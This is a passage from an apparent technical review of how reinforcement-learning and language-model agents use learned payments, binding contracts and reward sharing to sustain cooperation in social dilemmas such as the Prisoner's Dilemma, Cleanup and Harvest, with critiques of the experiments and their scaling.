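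Payments can therefore shrink below the threshold without ending cooperation, but only because the recipient has stopped exploring. A recipient that kept trying other moves would eventually find that defecting brings a higher reward and stop cooperating, and the payer would have to raise its offer again.

Yang and colleagues say they do not know how to prevent an agent from misusing its incentive function to exploit others. LIO recipients cannot refuse a payment, and they suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept some incentives and reject others. But the naive learner above would gain nothing by refusing 1.1 if the alternative were mutual defection, because −1.9 is better than −2. Refusing would help if it led the other agent to offer something better, such as its own cooperation. The recipient needs to be able to bargain over the whole arrangement, which a right to refuse single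 payments does not allow.

### Contracts that every agent must accept

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) has agents settle the payments before they play. One agent proposes a contract that specifies how much reward passes between the agents in each situation. Any other agent can veto it, in which case they play the original game. If all accept, the contract binds them. They may still choose any action, but the transfers happen automatically.

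The paper's example uses the same Prisoner's Dilemma as LIO, with a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each still gets −2. If only one defects, its reward falls from 0 to −1.5 and the cooperator's rises from −3 to −1.5. Each agent now does better by cooperating, whether the other cooperates (−1 rather than −1.5) or defects (−1.5 rather than −2). Both therefore cooperate, neither pays, and each gets −1. A veto would leave each with −2, so both have reason to sign.

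This transfer is the same one a revenue-neutral planner would make, but it doesn't require a planner. It also avoids the one-sided bargain that the LIO agent made with the naive learner, because the same fine applies to both agents.

A veto does not guarantee a fair share, however. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can observe the whole game and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium yields the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its behaviour at any point in the game, which rules out empty threats. The proof also implies that the proposer takes the entire gain. In the example, it could demand a fee of 1 for signing. The other agent would then get −1 − 1 = −2, the same as if it refused, and the proposer would get −1 + 1 = 0. The total is higher than with the LIO agent's one-sided payment,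 but the weaker party is no better off.

Christoffersen and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that designers who care about fairness limit the size of the transfers, though this may reduce welfare. They also show that with the seemingly natural remedy of letting several agents make proposals, the result may no longer be the best for the group.

Compensation matters most when cooperating leaves some agents worse off in the game itself. In one of the paper's tests, cars approach a merge with an ambulance behind them. Each step of delay reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and a car's by only 1, so the cars should give way, but they gain nothing from it. The ambulance can offer a contract that pays each car in proportion to its distance behind the ambulance when the ambulance passes the merge. Agents trained with contracts earned much more in total than agents trained selfishly without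 them.

Contracts also worked in Cleanup, where the other agents paid a cleaner up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it removed. Ordinary reinforcement learning did poorly at finding good contracts there with four or eight agents, so Christoffersen and colleagues split training into two stages. The agents first learn to play under randomly chosen contracts, then learn which ones to propose and accept. Agents trained this way earned at least as much in total as agents under joint control, and far more than agents that could give one another rewards during play.

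However, the researchers had already decided what each contract would reward, so the agents settled only the amount. LIO's incentive function, by contrast, has to learn that cleaning is worth paying for. Contracts thus remove the problem of consent but require more work from the designer, who has to know which behaviour helps the group.

### Sharing rewards instead of buying actions

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, propose that agents commit in advance to give one another fixed shares of whatever they earn. The agreement doesn't need to specify how agents behave, because an agent with a stake in the others' success has a reason to help them. The researchers examine how much of its own reward each agent can keep while cooperation remains its best choice whatever the others do.

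In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, suppose each player keeps a share s of its rewards and gives the rest to the other. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 and defecting earns 4s. Against a defector, cooperating earns 4(1 − s), because the defector shares its 4, and defecting earns 1. Cooperating earns more in both cases if s is below 3/4, so each player needs to give away slightly more than a quarter of its rewards. When both cooperate, the gifts cancel out and each still gets 3.

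Willis and colleagues find that players in Chicken and Stag Hunt can keep at most two thirds of their own rewards if the dilemma is to be resolved. By this measure, Stag Hunt is harder to resolve than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Yet a trusted outsider can resolve Stag Hunt without paying anything, by promising to pay only in the one situation players fear, cooperating alone. Players who give away a fixed share of their rewards do so in every situation, so the share has to be large enough for the worst one.

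The agreement requires a way to bind the agents, such as a legal contract or a program that makes the transfers automatically, and a form of reward that all of them value equally. It doesn't require outside money, a list of approved actions, or knowledge of how the other agents learn. Willis and colleagues consider a single decision before play simpler than methods like LIO, in which an agent must decide what to pay for every action in every situation.

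The share of reward that players must give away to sustain cooperation depends on who affects whom. Willis and colleagues construct two three-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting earns a player 1 and cooperating gives the others 3 in total. If the two others split the 3 equally, each player can keep at most three fifths of its reward. If all 3 goes to one of them, each player can keep three quarters, provided it gives the remaining quarter to the player whose cooperation benefits it. Sharing with both would give part of the incentive to a player whose choice doesn't affect its reward.

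When every player affects every other, each player's stake in any one of the others shrinks as the group grows. With n players and the same costs and benefits, a player that keeps a share s of its own reward loses s by cooperating and gains 3(1 − s)/(n − 1) through its shares in the others' rewards. Cooperating therefore leaves it no worse off only if s is at most 3/(n + 2). In the ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma from the 2018 planner experiments, that limit is a quarter, so the players would have to give away at least three quarters of everything they earned.

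Reward sharing makes cooperation the best choice for players who have signed an agreement, but a player can still do better by not signing. In the three-player game where the benefits are split equally, two players could sign an agreement and both cooperate. Each would get 1.5, more than the 1 they get when all three defect, so they have reason to go ahead without the third. The third player would defect and get 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4, compared with 3 if it had signed too. It therefore gains by holding out unless the other two refuse to proceed without it. The veto in formal contracts removes this gain, because a single refusal returns everyone to the original game, but only if the remaining players cannot draw up a smaller contract of their own.

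## Do the gains hold in larger groups, changed rewards and other games?

Learned payments, like reward sharing, may work less well as a group grows, but researchers have tested them mostly in small groups. The table gives the number of agents in the main experiments with each method.

| Method | Matrix games | Escape Room | Cleanup | Coin | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 planner | 2, 10 | 2 | – | 2 | – |
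| MetaGrad | – | 2, 5, 10 | 2 | – | – |
| IQ-Flow | 2 | 5, 10 | 2 | – | – |
| LOPT | – | 2, 3 | 2, 5 | – | – |
| LIO | 2 | 2, 3, 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 | 2, 4 | 12 |
| Give-reward actions | 2 | 2, 3 | 2 | – | 10 |
| MATE | 2 | – | – | 2, 4, 6 | 12 |
| DRIVE | 2 | – | – | 2, 4 | 12 |

Learned payments have worked well with ten or more agents only in Escape Room and in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the planner could treat each player separately. The good results with twelve agents came from MATE and DRIVE, which use exchange rules fixed in advance rather than learned.

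Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the LIO paper, raised the question of group size in 2020. One asked for tests with five, seven or ten agents and a comparison with Social Influence, a method that rewards agents for affecting what others do and that had already done well in larger games.

Yang and colleagues replied to NeurIPS that LIO should scale because a giver handles its recipients one at a time. They added the five-agent run of Escape Room and left large populations to future work. Their argument is about the amount of computation, which is still manageable with twelve agents. If every agent can pay every other, two agents form 2 giver-recipient pairs and twelve form 132. The bigger problem is probably that agents in a large group can leave the paying to others, which Escape Room hardly tests.

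Yang and colleagues' answer about Social Influence is weaker. The method had no public code, so they compared published scores from the original five-agent Cleanup. Inequity-averse agents had reached about 250 within 160 million steps, and Social Influence agents 200 within 300 million. Since LIO had beaten inequity-averse agents, they inferred that it compared well with Social Influence too. However, LIO had beaten them in a different game, with two agents on a small map. The reviewer raised the paper's score, citing additional experiments with Social Influence, although Yang and colleagues reported no new run of that method in their reply.

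Another reviewer asked how the cost coefficient affected the results. Yang and colleagues agreed that trying a range of values would be informative. The published appendix describes what goes wrong when the coefficient is too high or too low and reports that 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well.

### How small the small Cleanup is

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) used Cleanup with its standard settings in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*. Their agents have built-in social preferences and do not learn to pay one another, but the standard game shows how much Yang and colleagues simplified theirs.

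| | LIO's Cleanup | Standard Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Usual number of agents | 2 | 5 |
| Map | 7 × 7 or 10 × 10 | 20 × 25 |
| Steps per episode | 50 | 1,000 |
| What an agent sees | Whole map | 15 × 15 window |
| Turning around | No | Yes |
| Penalising others | No | Target loses 50, user loses 1 |

Yang and colleagues argue that their changes make the dilemma harder, because an agent that cannot turn has to leave the apples to its partner while it cleans. That is true of the fixed direction. But if the fixed direction were the main source of difficulty, the game should have been easier for LIO once agents could turn. Instead, LIO failed on both maps in the tests by Hua and colleagues. Turning also gives agents more to learn, so the two effects are hard to separate.

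The wider view probably helps LIO more than the fixed direction hurts it. In the standard game an agent sees at most 45% of the map, so a harvester in the orchard often cannot see the river. LIO's incentive function relies on the image to detect whether a cleaning beam removed any waste, so such a harvester could reward another agent for firing the beam but not for actually removing waste.

### Rewards that grow, shrink or swing

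In all these tests the payoffs stay the same throughout training. Altmann and colleagues note that real rewards may drift, for instance when sensors wear out, demand shifts or people change how they give feedback. They compared DRIVE with LIO, MATE, inequity aversion and naive learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coin with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve. They ran each method 20 times for 4,000 epochs of ten episodes each.

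Total reward is a poor measure when rewards keep changing, so the experiments measured behaviour instead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the measure was the number of rounds in which both players cooperated. In Coin, it was the share of collected coins that matched the collecting player's colour. In Harvest, it was the average time step at which agents picked apples, because a group that strips the orchard early has nothing to pick later.

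With fixed rewards, DRIVE was competitive with every other method in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where LIO agents also cooperated well. DRIVE and MATE did best in the other three games, with DRIVE slightly ahead in four-agent Coin and MATE slightly ahead in Harvest. In two-agent Coin, both beat the published results for Proximal LOLA (Zhao and colleagues' variant of LOLA), which had beaten LIO.

Altmann and colleagues then transformed every agent's rewards according to one of four schedules. None of them changes which outcomes the players prefer, except at moments when all rewards become equal. They do change how large a payment has to be. At the original scale of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a LIO agent must pay over 1 more for cooperating than for defecting, and this threshold moves in step with the rewards:

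| Schedule | Rewards multiplied by | Gap needed between the payments |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 1, rising to 5 | 1, rising to 5 |
| Exponential decay | 1, falling to 0.018 | 1, falling to 0.018 |
| Steps | 10, plus 1 every 1,000 epochs | 10, plus 1 every 1,000 epochs |
| Damped wave | Swings to 0 and back, with shrinking peaks | Swings to 0 and back |

Reward multipliers that grew, decayed or changed in steps had no significant effect on DRIVE. A wave-shaped multiplier caused occasional dips, from which DRIVE quickly recovered. This multiplier reaches zero near epochs 785, 2,356 and 3,927, when cooperating briefly makes no difference to an agent's reward.

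LIO's cooperation stayed stable in four-agent Coin under every schedule but fell significantly in the other games, and LIO was especially sensitive to the wave schedule. MATE maintained its cooperation only in Harvest under steady growth. In every other case it became much less cooperative, sometimes falling below naive learners, and it did not recover from the dips caused by the wave. Inequity-averse agents never beat naive learners in either version of Coin.

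#### Why a payment stops fitting

Altmann and colleagues rescaled each agent's returns to the same average and spread in every epoch, so multiplying all rewards by ten does not change a naive learner's updates. The problem must therefore involve the incentives.

LIO's payments in the Prisoner's Dilemma could not exceed 3. Under the step schedule, the gap has to be more than 10 from the start, so no incentive function could have worked. Under steady growth, the limit of 3 becomes too low halfway through training.

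Decay creates a different problem because it shrinks the benefit of a payment but not the charge for making it. In the simple model from the LIO proof, with a step size of 0.01, an extra unit of payment raises the giver's next reward by 0.02. Altmann and colleagues gave the charge a weight of 0.001, which is too small to matter at first. By the end of the decay, the benefit has fallen to about 0.0004, so the giver would cut its offer whenever the recipient cooperated more than about 37% of the time.

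MATE is also sensitive to the scale of rewards. Its token of 1 is exactly the minimum needed at the original scale, so any growth in rewards makes it too small. After rewards decay, the same token is worth about 55 times what a player gains by defecting, and agents may prioritize collecting tokens over earning rewards from the game.

Inequity aversion fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma because of its settings, not because of scale. The settings, which Altmann and colleagues took from earlier work, penalise an agent by 5 times the amount it falls behind but only 0.05 times the amount it gets ahead. An exploited cooperator therefore gets −3 − 15 = −18, while the defector gets −0.15, which is still better than the −1 for mutual cooperation. Fear rises from 1 to 16, and greed hardly falls. A weight above one third on getting ahead would have removed the greed, so this is a poor test of the idea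 of inequity aversion.

#### How far the comparison can be trusted

Altmann and colleagues ran LIO, MATE and inequity aversion themselves. They tuned the shared training settings in the Prisoner's Dilemma and two-agent Coin, with rewards fixed, and used the same settings in every other experiment. This is a reasonable test of how the methods perform after a change without retuning, but some choices put LIO at a disadvantage.

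The clearest case is Harvest, where they capped each payment at 0.25, the largest penalty in the game. Yang and colleagues had set their ceilings high enough to also cover whatever a recipient gives up by cooperating. In Harvest, a recipient can give up an apple worth 1, so no single agent could fully compensate another for leaving an apple on the tree. A ceiling that followed the size of recent rewards might also have helped LIO under growth and steps.

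LIO's steady cooperation in four-agent Coin may be less impressive than it looks. Under the step schedule, a coin is worth at least 10, while the other three agents together can pay at most 6 per step. If cooperation does not change under those conditions, it may never have depended much on the payments.

DRIVE was tested only with reward changes that affect every agent equally, which its proof already covers. A worn sensor would more likely affect only one agent. Suppose two players cooperate and earn 3 each, but a fault multiplies the first player's reward by ten. They now report 30 and 3, so the first player is penalized as if it had exploited the second. Applying the exchange rule in both directions leaves the first player with 30 − 27 − 27 = −24 and the second with 3 + 27 + 27 = 57.

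In Harvest, DRIVE's total reward and equality also stayed stable under the schedules, but agents using MATE disabled each other less often than agents using DRIVE, except under the step schedule.

### New agents and sudden shocks

*IQ-Flow* tested whether a planner's incentives still work when the agents change but the rewards do not. It trained the planner in two-agent Cleanup, froze it, and applied its incentives to untrained actor-critic agents. These agents learned much faster and performed better than agents trained on a shared reward.

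This is good evidence that the incentives did not depend on the history of the agents the planner trained with. The difference in speed is harder to interpret, because the frozen planner had already trained for a full run and the agents with a shared reward had no such head start. The new agents also used the same learning algorithm and map as the old ones. A planner meant for open environments would have to work with agents and maps that differ from those it trained on.

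Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, tested whether learned rewards can help a group survive a shock. The designer learns a reward function once, before training the agents, and adds it to what each agent earns by eating apples. Nobody pays anybody in these experiments, and the method is closest to a planner that sets its incentives in advance and never revises them.

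In a simplified version of Harvest, two agents share a tree with 16 apples on an eight-by-eight grid. The researchers recorded 500 episodes of random play in which some apples disappeared halfway through. They scored each episode by comparing its apples eaten, apples left, inequality and time between meals with those in undisturbed play. They then fitted a reward function that gives higher totals to episodes with better scores.

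The final test used three shocks in episodes of up to 5,000 steps. Apples vanished at step 1,250, regrowth slowed from step 2,500, and one agent moved at random from step 3,750 to step 3,900. Agents with the learned reward ate the last apple in 13.2% of 500 episodes, far less often than agents rewarded only for apples. They also ate more and kept the tree alive longer. Their resilience score was significantly better than that of ordinary learners, but not significantly better than that of agents trained as a team with a method called QMIX.

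With four agents and three trees on a 16-by-16 grid, the group ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, while ordinary learners did so in 25 of 50. The group still ate more and lasted longer than ordinary learners, but the difference in resilience scores was no longer significant.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues chose this reward function from 27 variants, partly because agents trained with it seldom ate the last apple. Its success on that measure is therefore less surprising, although the shocks in the final test were new. The chosen variant relied on six hand-picked features, such as each agent's distance from the nearest apple. Versions that worked directly from the state of the game did worse, possibly because 500 episodes were too few to learn from.

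### Language models that pay and punish

A reviewer of the LIO paper asked what the currency of reward might be in the real world. For agents built on large language models, it can be points or tokens described in a prompt. These agents' parameters stay fixed during the game, so they do not learn from payments the way the agents discussed so far do. They read the rules and the history, then decide. Their behaviour is therefore little evidence about LIO or MetaGrad, but it does show whether payments can support cooperation among agents that can reason about them in advance.

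In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven such agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool, which grows by 60% and is then split equally. Before contributing, it chooses between a group that allows rewards and punishments and one that does not. Each reward or punishment costs the giver 1 token. A reward adds 1 token to the recipient's payoff, and a punishment subtracts 3.

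| Agents | Average contribution (of 20) | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Each agent would earn 52 per round if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody contributed. People in the experiment this one is based on contributed 18.3 on average and punished more often than they rewarded, whereas all the models rewarded more often than they punished.

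That preference had a practical advantage, because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four. The o3-mini agents always joined the group with sanctions, and their contributions alone would have brought them about 46.6 each. They ended up with 41.5, so punishing wiped out most of what they had gained by cooperating.

The study does not show that rewards caused the high contributions, because agents chose their own group each round and the more cooperative models may have been more likely to choose the group with sanctions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues avoided telling the models what to aim for, so a model that contributed freely may not have been trying to maximise its own payoff, in which case it did not face a dilemma.

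In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each model to maximise its own points. They tested six models or settings from 2024 and 2025 on four one-shot games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. Without any help, only the oldest model, GPT-4o, often cooperated. The others nearly always defected, whether or not they used extended reasoning.

In the version with contracts, each model proposes payments between the players that depend on what they do. The players vote on the proposals, decide whether to accept the winning one, and then play. On a scale where 0 means everybody defects and 1 means everybody cooperates, the average score rose from 0.07 to 0.80. Letting players hand their decision to a mediator gave 0.70, and repeating the game with the same partner gave 0.59. When players changed partners but could see each other's records, the score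 was at most 0.32.

Cooperation was at least as good as defection, whatever the other players did, under 94% of the contracts proposed in the public goods game and 81% of those proposed in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models were less successful at writing such contracts for a game in which one player must trust another to share the proceeds of an investment.

The gains were uneven, however. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which better-scoring models gradually replace worse ones, the average under contracts rose to almost 1 because models that handle contracts badly were replaced, without any model learning to handle them better.

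Contracts also failed with some models in Stag Hunt, where they should have been least necessary because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. They were the only mechanism that did not get GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-30B to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models, and that this could matter more in complex games. They ran each combination of models only three times, so their averages are more reliable than the results for any single combination. They left sequential social dilemmas to future work, so their contracts covered only single choices from a payoff table that every player could read.
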